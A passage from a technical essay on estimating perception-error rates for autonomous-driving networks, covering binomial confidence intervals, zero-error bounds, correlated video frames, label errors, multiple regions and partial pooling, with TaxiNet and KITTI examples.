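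The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which represents the beliefs of someone with no particular information about the rate. After $k$ errors in $n$ observations, the distribution becomes a beta with parameters $k+½$ and $n-k+½$, and the interval is its middle 95%. Someone who accepts the starting distribution can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the interval, which is not a valid conclusion from the other methods. However, there is no guarantee of how often the interval will contain the true rate in repeated tests.

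With only 20 observations, the methods differ visibly. (The Jeffreys limits are from Brown and colleagues.)

| Errors in 20 | Wald | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 11.7% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 2.1% to 28.4% |

If the true rate is 12%, the Jeffreys interval after 20 clean images ends too low, at 11.7%. At that rate, a set of 20 is clean $0.88^{20}$ or 7.8% of the time, about three times the intended 2.5% error rate for the upper end. The Wilson interval has the same fault to a lesser degree, since its upper end is too low 2.9% of the time at a true rate of 16.2%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) plots the coverage of upper bounds for this sample size, and only Clopper-Pearson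 stays at or above its stated level for every rate.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than the alternatives. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for samples of 40 or fewer, which seems right for general use. For example, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Wilson intervals for rates in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between groups of patients, where an overly wide interval could hide a real difference. For a safety claim, only the upper limit matters, and the error count is usually close to zero, where the coverage of the shorter intervals falls below the stated level. Brown and colleagues make an exception for anyone who needs strict coverage, and their modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper-Pearson limit when there are zero errors. Cleaveland and colleagues chose Clopper-Pearson for their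 braking study because its coverage never drops below the nominal level.

### No errors at all

The Clopper-Pearson bound has a simple form when $k$ is zero. The probability of $n$ independent observations without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3.0 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They give it for $n$ above 30. The approximation is already close at $n = 30$, where the exact bound after no deaths is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

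Turned round, the formula gives the size of test that a claim needs. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

independent observations without an error. At 99% confidence they need 46,050. If their plan allows for one error, the 95% figure rises to about 47,400, and for two errors to about 63,000.

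Engineers have to choose the number of observations and the number of errors they will allow before they see the results. Suppose a team aims for 29,956 observations without an error, gets one error, and continues to 47,400, hoping for no more. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the team has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second, so its "95%" claim has a 7.6% chance of being wrong. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the error, they have a new network and must restart the count from zero.

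A model that meets the claim can still easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed maximum, it gets through 29,956 observations without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 1 in 100,000, it passes only 74% of the time. A team that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a model with a rate far below the claimed maximum or a larger test that tolerates a few errors.

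Some statisticians criticize zero-error bounds. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the bounds' pessimism compounds when people combine several of them. Suppose ten equally common regions have 300 clean observations each. Each region's bound is about 1%, so the weighted average is also about 1%, although 3,000 clean observations from the whole mix would support a bound of 0.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar criticism and recommends a Bayesian starting distribution that reflects what people already know. It also warns that supposedly neutral starting distributions give different results. For 2,101 clean observations, for example, the Jeffreys distribution gives a 95% bound of 0.09%, while one that treats all rates as equally likely gives 0.14%.

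The objection is good when the aim is the best estimate of total risk, but less persuasive for a claim about a single region. An informative starting distribution typically comes from an earlier version of the network or a different region, so the claim depends on whether that evidence applies to the current network and region.

### The TaxiNet table with intervals

The TaxiNet heading table from Păsăreanu and colleagues has enough images in each row for the three better methods to agree within about 0.1 percentage points. These are the Clopper-Pearson values:

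| True heading | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2,287 of 7,035 | 32.5% | 31.4% to 33.6% | 33.4% |
| Left | 91 of 2,101 | 4.3% | 3.5% to 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Right | 955 of 1,972 | 48.4% | 46.2% to 50.7% | 50.3% |

If the images are independent, chance therefore doesn't explain why the network is so much worse when the aircraft points right. All three intervals are much narrower than the gap between bright and dark images.

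In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, TaxiNet never classified the aircraft as pointing right. With no errors observed, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/2101}$, or about 0.14%. But Păsăreanu and colleagues used the observed shares as probabilities in their model of the taxiing aircraft, so the model gives this error a probability of 0.

This cell is dangerous to leave out. In their model, if the aircraft points left but the network reports it as on the centreline and pointing right, the controller turns it further left. The next step takes its heading past the 35-degree limit, which counts as a failure. If the network instead reports the heading as "straight", with the same position estimate, the aircraft only drifts.

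The position table has eight more empty cells, some of which are weaker evidence of a low misperception rate than others. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right when it was far to the left of the centreline, but the data contain only 398 such images. The upper bound on that rate is therefore 0.75%, five times as high as for the heading cell, although the model uses 0 for both.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the aircraft's overall failure probability. They note that, strictly, each empty cell should have its own uncertain probability. But adding these cells raised the computing time in one comparison from about 6 seconds to 141, and for most of the properties they wanted to check they got no result. In the one case where they could compare the intervals with and without the empty cells, the two were almost the same, so they left the cells out.

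Setting empty cells to zero is reasonable for TaxiNet but would be a bad practice for a better network. TaxiNet reads right as left in 211 of 1,972 images (10.7%), and this mistake leads to the mirror image of the same failure, so an extra 0.14% makes little difference. In a network good enough for real use, most of the dangerous cells would be empty, and setting them to zero would leave much of the risk out of the calculation.

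### Frames from the same drive

All these numbers assume independent observations. For video, the usual correction begins with the variance of an average. Suppose each drive contributes $m$ frames to a region, each frame's error indicator (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two frames from the same drive have correlation $\rho$. The sum over a drive has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so

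$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean over a drive}) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues shows how much this can matter. To measure a detector's reliability at each distance, they drove a simulated car towards a stationary Toyota Prius 500 times, at 6 metres a second from about 210 metres away. They collected 181,000 frames, or roughly 4,300 in each of 42 five-metre bins. Each run contributes about nine frames to a bin, all taken within a second and showing the same Prius from nearly the same distance. The study doesn't report a correlation, so the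 values of $\rho$ below are assumptions.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size per bin | 95% upper bound if a bin had no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,300 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2,450 | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 900 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 500 | 0.60% |

When $\rho$ is 1, all the frames from one run are right or wrong together, and the effective sample size is the number of runs. A faster camera helps very little. With $\rho$ at 0.5, doubling the frame rate to get 8,600 frames in each bin would raise the effective sample size only from 900 to about 945. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of runs divided by $\rho$, which is 1,000 here, however many frames each run produces.

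At 10 frames a second, recording 29,956 frames takes 50 minutes. If the claim of 1 in 10,000 instead requires 29,956 separate approaches of 35 seconds each, as in this study, it takes 291 hours of driving.

#### Getting ρ from the data

Engineers can estimate $\rho$ from how much the error rate varies between runs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames overall and each run contributes nine frames. If the misses were independent, the runs' miss rates would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/9}$, or 10 percentage points. If the measured standard deviation is 22 points, the variance is 4.8 times what it would be under independence. That ratio is the design effect, and it implies that $\rho$ is about 0.48.

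This doesn't work when there are no errors, because every run then has the same miss rate and the data contain no information about $\rho$. Engineers can still bound the error rate without $\rho$ by counting a run as bad if it contains any error. If 500 independent runs are clean, the probability of a bad run is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. When all runs are about equally long, the share of wrong frames can't be higher than the share of bad runs, so 0.6% also bounds the per-frame error rate, whatever the value of $\rho$.

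The same substitution helps when a study publishes only totals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, had 670 generated answers to 52 prompts but kept only the overall rate. It therefore gives a Wilson interval for a sample of 52, which is much wider and much more credible than one for a sample of 670.

The design effect also assumes that any two frames in a run are equally correlated. This is plausible for nine frames within a second but not for a half-hour drive, where frames 20 minutes apart may have little in common. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) considers a case where the correlation fades over time. Odometry estimates a vehicle's position by adding up its movements, so an error in one sensor scan carries over to the next. If consecutive scans have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the average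 error over a track of 1,000 scans is 179 times what the formula for independent scans gives, and the 95% interval is 13 times as wide. The 1,000 scans give only as much information about the average error as between five and six independent ones.

### Resampling whole drives

The bootstrap does not require a formula for the correlation. An analyst draws a new data set from the old one, at random and with replacement, calculates the error rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For video, the analyst must draw whole drives with all their frames. Drawing single frames would treat them as independent and make the interval as falsely narrow as the binomial one.

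*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for nuScenes. Its 6,019 test frames come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, so each of the 2,000 resamples draws 150 scenes and takes all their frames. Because each scene stays intact, the method works for drives of different lengths and for correlation that fades over time. For a single long recording, the odometry study recommends drawing contiguous stretches longer than the errors' correlation length.

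Resampling has two serious weaknesses when errors are rare. First, if the data contain no errors, neither does any resample, and the interval is 0% to 0%. The Wald interval fails in the same way, so a region without errors needs the run-counting bound instead. Second, the intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a couple of dozen drives, and real datasets can have fewer. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, bases one set of its intervals on 19 original recordings, and on 13 for a subset. If an error count used 19 recordings as its independent units, a result with no errors would still be consistent with a rate as high as 14.6%.

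#### Drives that resemble each other

Separate drives may not be independent either. The scenes in a driving dataset are often short clips cut from longer logs, so scenes from one log share the same car, streets and weather. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore calculates its intervals twice, once by drawing scenes and once by drawing whole logs, and treats a change in a driving score as supported only if both intervals exclude zero in the same direction. Four of the changes it discusses have log-level intervals that include zero.

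Errors at the same site can also be correlated. A detector may lose pedestrians against one particular hedge and miss them on every drive past it. Suppose 500 clean runs come from ten sites, 50 from each, and the correlation between runs at the same site is 0.1 (again an assumption). The design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$, which reduces the effective sample size from 500 to 85 and raises the 95% bound from 0.6% to 3.5%. This small correlation has a large effect because each site has so many runs.

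Weather works in the same way. A team that collected all its "bright" TaxiNet images on one clear morning would have missed the afternoon shadow however many times it taxied up and down, and one that collected them all on one clear afternoon would have thought bright light much worse than it is. For a claim about bright conditions in general, the number of different days and airfields may matter more than the number of runs. The practical rule is to resample at the highest level where errors plausibly share a cause, and to plan the data collection so that there are enough units at that level. In a simulator this is cheap, because the software can draw a new site, time and weather for every run. The runs are then independent samples of the simulator's conditions, though not of the real world's. (Whether errors also coincide in operation, for instance in two sensors at once, is a separate problem.)

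### Errors in the reference labels

Everything so far takes the reference labels as the truth, but human annotators make mistakes too.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. It counted an object as a pedestrian if the recheck gave it a probability above 80%. It found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with badly fitting boxes, a total of 384 label errors against 896 original labels. With other probability thresholds and minimum object sizes, the errors range from 4% to 76% of the original labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also counts wrong classes, and it checks the whole of each KITTI image, including areas the original annotators had marked "don't care". Some of its missing labels may therefore be people the annotators deliberately skipped.

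Label errors can raise or lower the measured error rate. If 1% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 1%, because its correct answers don't match the wrong labels. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 images has a measured rate of 1.01%. Labelling more images in the same way won't distinguish the two models, because nobody knows the label error rate precisely enough to subtract it.

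Annotation errors are more worrying for safety when the annotators and the detector miss the same people. Suppose a region contains 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them, mostly half-hidden or in deep shade. The detector misses 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900. The true miss rate is 10%, but the measured rate is only 4.4% (40 of 900) because the test leaves out the 60 missed pedestrians who were never labelled. The KITTI miss rates for heavily occluded pedestrians may well have this problem, since annotators can easily miss hidden people too.

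For a yes-or-no task, engineers can put a limit on the damage. A real error can escape the count only if the label is wrong as well, so

$$p_{\text{true}} \le p_{\text{measured}} + e,$$

where $e$ is the share of observations with a wrong label. If $e$ could be 0.5%, then 30,000 independent observations without a counted error support a claim of about 0.51%, not 0.01%. The same zero-error arithmetic applies to $e$. An audit of 300 randomly chosen labels that finds nothing wrong only shows that $e$ is below about 1%, and supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 in this way would take an audit of about 30,000 labels or more.

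Auditors can save work by checking only the few cases where the model and the label disagree, but then every correction they make lowers the measured rate. They can find labels that wrongly count against the model, but never errors that the model and the annotator share.

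## Estimating many small regions at once

The bounds so far apply to one region with its own test data. In practice, a team has one test set and dozens of regions. The number of regions grows much faster than the number of conditions. Five conditions with four values each (four kinds of weather, four levels of light and so on) make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ regions.

A sample of 30,000 independent observations would average about 29 per region, but real conditions are spread very unevenly. Suppose each of the five conditions has one common value that covers 70% of driving and three uncommon values at 10% each, and the conditions vary independently. The region with all five common values would be expected to get about 5,000 observations. The 243 regions with five uncommon values would average 0.3 observations each, and the 405 regions with four uncommon values would average about two. These 648 regions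 make up nearly two-thirds of the table.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by sex, age band and ethnicity makes 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten patients. Testers tend to drop such groups or merge them into "other". Sutariya and Petersen let users of their toolbox set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine, which keeps the results readable. For a safety claim, however, dropping a region with no observations hides the fact that the upper bound on its misperception rate is 100%.

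### Many bounds at once

Suppose a team calculates a separate 95% upper bound for each of 20 regions. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as one of the 20 may be too low. If the regions' data are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 1,024 regions, as many as 51 bounds may be too low on average, and the team can't tell which.

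The simplest correction uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the total at 5% over $m$ regions, each region gets an allowance of $0.05/m$. This works even if the regions' errors are related. For a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the number of error-free observations per region becomes

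$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/m)}{\ln(1-0.0001)}.$$

| Regions | Confidence for each region | Error-free observations per region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | about 29,960 | about 29,960 |
| 20 | 99.75% | about 59,900 | about 1.2 million |
| 1,024 | 99.995% | about 99,300 | about 102 million |

Going from one region to 20 doubles the data each region needs, but going from 20 to 1,024 increases it by only another two-thirds, because the amount grows logarithmically with the number of regions, $m$. The total grows mostly because more regions need data.

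A team doesn't need the correction if it will claim only that all 20 regions are below 1 in 10,000, and only when every region passes its own 95% test. If some region is really above the limit, that region passes at most 5% of the time, so the team makes a false claim at most 5% of the time. The uncorrected 29,960 observations per region are therefore enough. The team does need the correction if it can act on some regions' results and not others. If all 20 rates are just above the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one region passes, and a team that approves driving in whichever regions passed will then approve a region that is above the limit. The correction is also necessary when a later analysis relies on all 20 bounds being correct.

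The union bound gives wider margins than necessary when regions overlap, as "rain" and "rain at night" do, because their estimates tend to be wrong together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take advantage of this. For each resampled test set, they recalculate every region's result and measure its gap from the original. They scale the gaps by the number of test examples in each region, since the smallest regions would otherwise usually have the largest gaps, and then record the largest scaled gap. After many repetitions, the 95% quantile of these largest gaps sets the margin for all the regions at once.

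One example tests a prediction band that should contain the true value for 90% of inputs. It uses 4,000 data points and 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input, which runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the band contains the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

Those ranges are large, however, and the method does badly on small groups. In the version Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin widens at the usual square-root rate as groups shrink to a chosen size, which is 1% of the data in their example. Below that size, it widens with the inverse square of the group's size. A group with 0.1% of the data therefore has a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 1%, instead of about three times. Most of the 1,024 driving regions would be below the 1% threshold. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples,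 and a region with two or three errors is too small a sample to rely on it.

#### Flags and certificates

Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group, which means showing that the model works well enough for it, from flagging a group as a likely problem. They use a looser standard for flags because a false flag leads to unnecessary investigation, while a false certificate may expose people to harm. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. As an example, they audited COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They examined 58 groups formed from race, sex and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, holding the false discovery rate to 10%.

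A list of flagged driving regions is a good guide to where to test next. Certifying regions by the same standard would be a mistake, because a 10% false discovery rate allows about ten bad regions in every 100 certified.

The choice of test matters when groups are small. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates 26 groups that share 1,000 observations, about 38 each, and applies the same false-discovery control to several tests. One of the paper's tests detected bad groups better than the ordinary t-test, especially when the data were skewed. Misperception data are extremely skewed when errors are rare, because nearly every observation is a zero.

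Comparing every pair of 32 groups takes 496 tests, which requires a severe correction for multiple comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen instead run one test per group, comparing it with the people who differ from it in every attribute. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. The equivalent for "rain at night" is a comparison with dry daytime. Running fewer tests makes the correction much less severe, but the comparison leaves out dry nights and rainy days, so it can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness.

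### Regions found by searching

Engineers often look for weak regions by searching the test set for clusters of errors. Regions found this way look worse than they are. Suppose a test set has 200 regions with 50 observations each, and the true error rate is 4% in all of them. There is about an even chance that at least one region has seven or more errors, an observed rate of at least 14%. If engineers test that region again with new observations, they should expect a rate of about 4%. If they can draw boundaries anywhere, they can enclose only the errors and get an observed rate of 100% for any network that makes mistakes on the test set.

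Searching for good regions is more dangerous. Suppose the true rate is 10% in all 200 regions, and each has 30 observations. By luck, eight or nine regions will have no errors, which gives each of them a 95% upper bound of 9.5%. The bounds fail in only about 4% of the 200 regions, within the 5% that a 95% bound allows. But a team that limited the ODD to regions where the network seemed to work well would select exactly those eight or nine, and all their bounds would be too low. With the union-bound correction for 200 regions, the bound for a region with no errors would be 24%, which is valid but probably too high to be useful.

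A better remedy is for the team to search one part of its data by any method, fix the boundaries, and then calculate the bounds from fresh data not used in the search. The calibration set for a decision tree serves this purpose. Using fresh data also reduces the multiplicity problem, because a team that searches 200 regions and picks three needs to correct only for three. The fresh data has to come from different drives, since frames from a drive the team has already searched are near-copies of the old ones. If the team moves a boundary after seeing the new results, it needs fresh data again.

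Sutariya and Petersen use the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for cases where researchers look at the results before choosing which subgroups to test. They treat it as a form of malpractice, which is fair when someone reports the result as if they had planned the test. Searching the results for subgroups is fine in itself, and TaxiNet's researchers found the aircraft shadow that way.

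### Why no method can cover every region

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show how little can be guaranteed for every possible region without assumptions about the data. Such a guarantee would make it unnecessary to estimate regions separately. They study intervals that should contain a patient's outcome with 95% probability. A method can meet that standard on average over all patients and still miss the outcome of every patient under 25, as long as it succeeds for more than 95% of the rest. Earlier work had shown that any method that guarantees 95% probability for every exact combination of continuous characteristics, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite average length.

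Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the failures, 0.5% of patients, are in one group that makes up 10% of patients, the intervals fail for only 5% of that group. These intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for every distribution.

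A low average can hide a high misperception rate in a small region. If the overall rate is $p$, the rate in a region that makes up a share $\delta$ of use can be as high as $p/\delta$. To use the overall rate to show that every region making up 1% of driving has a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team would have to show that the overall rate is below 1 in a million. That takes about three million independent error-free observations.

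A misperception rate at one exact condition, such as a certain distance and sun angle, is the average of an indicator that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) finds that, without assumptions about the data, estimating a median at a given point is as hard as predicting the next outcome there. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of similar limits for averages and medians at a point. A test set almost never contains the same continuous conditions twice, so the data can't rule out a sudden jump in the error rate between two tested points.

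The solution is to seek a weaker guarantee or make stronger assumptions. Barber and colleagues obtain useful guarantees by considering only a limited class of groups, such as patients who are similar to each other. Such guarantees are harder to obtain for richer classes, but a fixed list of regions is a very limited class. Another option is to assume that the error rate changes gradually, but TaxiNet's high error rate during one hour in the early afternoon suggests that this is risky for time of day.

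### Where to spend the test effort

A team that can collect more data has to decide under which driving conditions to collect it. Suppose 90% of driving is in clear daylight with a miss rate of 1%, 9% is at night with a miss rate of 5%, and 1% is in fog with a miss rate of 20%. The overall miss rate is then 1.55%. Suppose also that the team can collect 3,000 independent observations.

Natural allocation follows actual use, so fog gets 30 observations. Equal allocation gives each region 1,000. Variance-based allocation, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, minimises the uncertainty in the overall rate by setting

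$$n_r \propto w_r\sqrt{p_r(1-p_r)},$$

where $w_r$ is the region's share of use and $p_r$ its rate. The table gives standard errors, which measure the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, in percentage points. The overall estimate weights each region by its share of use.

| Allocation | Clear, night, fog | Standard error for fog | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2,700, 270, 30 | 7.3 | 0.22 |
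| Equal | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Variance-based | 2,374, 520, 106 | 3.9 | 0.21 |

Variance-based allocation barely improves the overall estimate here. Equal allocation makes the fog estimate almost six times as precise and raises the overall standard error by only about a third, so it is a good choice for a table of regional rates. Showing that every region is below the same limit requires the same number of observations in each region, however rare the region is. Collecting 29,960 observations in fog by natural driving would take about three million observations in total.

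Variance-based allocation also depends on the error rates that the test is meant to estimate. Teams can get rough estimates from a small pilot test, but a region with no errors in the pilot has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula allocates it no observations. Setting a minimum number of observations for every region avoids this.

Once a team has oversampled rare regions, the raw error rate of the test set no longer describes normal use. With 1,000 observations from each region, the raw rate would be about 8.7%, more than five times the true overall rate, so the team has to weight the regional rates by the operational profile. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set like this for chest X-rays. It had 1,757 images, with up to 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five ethnic groups. The model's score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones fell from 0.84 on the validation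 images to 0.79 on this set. They expected a drop because the set was so varied, but they had also used the validation images to choose the final version of the model, which tends to inflate the validation score.

Oversampling has to add new observations. Repeating 30 fog images 33 times produces 990 images but no new information about fog. Similarly, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that giving a few real data points more weight makes the estimate depend heavily on those points and become very noisy.

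### Borrowing from other regions

Sometimes a team can't get more data for a region. It may have only 20 observations from rainy nights but hundreds from dry nights and rainy days, which provide some evidence of how well the detector works in darkness and on wet roads. Partial pooling estimates each region's rate from its own data and other regions' data, using a statistical model to set how much the other regions' data count.

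The simplest version adds imaginary observations. If a region has $k$ errors in $n$ observations, and the evidence from elsewhere is worth $m$ observations at a rate of $p_0$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k + m p_0}{n + m}.$$

Suppose a region has 2 errors in 20 observations, an observed rate of 10%, and the starting distribution (the prior, in Bayesian terms) is worth 100 observations at 2%. The prior contributes 2 errors in 100, so the pooled estimate is 4 in 120, or 3.3%. The region's own data make up a sixth of the total. With 200 errors in 2,000 observations, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the pooled estimate would be 9.6%.

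The 3.3% estimate is better if the region is one of a family whose true rates are scattered around 2%. Even if every region's true rate were exactly 2%, about 6% of them would have two or more errors in 20 observations, so a long table will contain many false alarms. A prior worth 100 observations implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If that spread is right, regions with two errors in 20 observations have an average true rate of 3.3%.

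The pooled estimate is dangerous if the region has a problem of its own. Suppose reflections from wet roads make the detector miss 30% of pedestrians on rainy nights. The team would expect six errors in 20 observations, and the pooled estimate would be 8 in 120, or 6.7%, which would make the region look only a little worse than average. The bounds have the same problem. For 2 errors in 20, the region's own data give a 95% upper bound of 28%. With the prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 6.4%. The whole difference comes from the assumption that this region resembles the others.

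The weight of the prior is therefore a safety-relevant choice. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from how much the regions differ. If the true rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then roughly

$$m \approx \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{\tau^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is 4 percentage points instead of 1.4, the prior carries only as much weight as about 12 observations, and the estimate for 2 errors in 20 rises from 3.3% to 7%. But the regions with enough data to help estimate $\tau$ are mostly the common ones, and rare regions may vary much more.

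### How the estimators decide what to borrow

A rainy night has more in common with dry nights and rainy days than with a clear morning. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues uses this kind of similarity. In driving terms, it writes the rate for a rainy night as a baseline, plus an effect of rain, plus an effect of night, plus an extra amount for the combination. It chooses the baseline $\theta_0$ and the effects $\theta$ to minimise

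$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

Here $Z_a$ is the observed rate in region $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is its estimated variance, and $\phi^a$ records which effects apply to the region. The first term measures how far the fitted rates are from the observed ones, giving more weight to precise rates. The second term penalises every nonzero effect. With $\lambda = 0$ the fitted rates equal the observed rates, and with a very large $\lambda$ every region gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to most of the data and checking it on the rest.

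*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of sum but assumes that the effects come from bell curves centred on zero. It fits the width of each curve using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the total squared error of the results without holding any data back. If weather effects vary widely and light effects hardly at all, the estimate for each region relies more on data from other regions with the same weather. The method needs only the rate and number of observations for each region, so companies that use the same detector could share these summaries without sharing their recordings.

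Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, work with a model's scores instead of its error rates. A detector that gives a pedestrian a score of 0.51 and one that gives 0.99 are both correct at a threshold of 0.5, but the first was nearly wrong. Miller and colleagues fit a statistical model of how the scores vary with the true class, the group and other known factors, then simulate many scores for each group and calculate its error rate from them. They also compare the statistical model's fit on held-out data with that of a simple curve drawn from each group's own scores, and advise going back to the group's own data if the statistical model fits worse.

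#### What the tests found

The researchers tested all three methods in a similar way. They treated the results on all of a large dataset as the truth, then tried to recover those results from a small sample.

Miller and colleagues used simulated heart-risk data for five million people and real records of 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from the hospital data. Their method helped most in the smallest groups. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of their statistical models beat the raw group estimates. But when the true scores depended on combinations of factors, a model that left out those combinations did worse than the raw estimates for one of their measures, even in some larger groups. The check on held-out data detected this. Their intervals contained the true value slightly less often than they should have.

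Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 from the same hospital data. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than both the raw estimates and model-based metrics, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should, while the intervals from model-based metrics contained it much less often than stated. Two much older and simpler pooling methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, were about as accurate as structured regression, so the added complexity may not be justified unless a team needs its intervals or wants to include additional factors.

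In the same study, the estimated miss rates did not differ detectably between groups, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the groups are equal. A second experiment used 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 speakers. They found evidence of an extra effect for combinations of race and sex when they treated the recordings as independent, but it disappeared when they first averaged over each speaker. Similarly, a team that counts frames instead of drives could find a "rain at night" effect that disappears when it averages over each drive.

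Khodak and colleagues found that SureMap beat structured regression on hospital and census data. They also tested it on groups of related datasets. For an income predictor in 50 US states and territories, sharing information between places typically halved the error of the raw estimates, but made them worse in two places. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. They warn that shrinking the estimates towards each other makes groups look more alike than they are, which can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. In a safety analysis, the same bias makes the worst regions look better than they are.

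These figures are averages over groups, so a method can do well on them while making its worst errors in the region that matters most. Structured regression and SureMap also assume that a single observation has the same variance in every group. This assumption fits rare errors poorly, because an observation from a region with a 20% error rate has about 160 times the variance of one from a region with a 0.1% rate.

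### Synthetic test data

Van Breugel and colleagues propose making more test data instead. Their method, 3S Testing, trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to produce many artificial cases for a small group, and runs the model under test on those cases. This can help, even though the generator has no information beyond the original test set, because the generator learns patterns from the large groups and applies them to the small ones. In effect, the method is partial pooling with the assumptions built into the generator, where they are harder to inspect.

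They tested it on five tables of medical, financial and census data, comparing its results with those from a much larger set of real cases. For groups defined by two characteristics, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 11.90, compared with 20.29 using the real test data alone. They measured the uncertainty of each estimate by training several generators and seeing how much the results differed. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than those from model-based metrics or from resampling the real data, and contained the true value more often.

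However, generators trained on the same data can all have the same gap, which makes their close agreement misleading. Van Breugel and colleagues say that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases. A binomial bound also doesn't apply to the output, because a million error-free artificial images of fog from a generator trained on 30 real ones are not a million independent observations.

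### From patients to pedestrians

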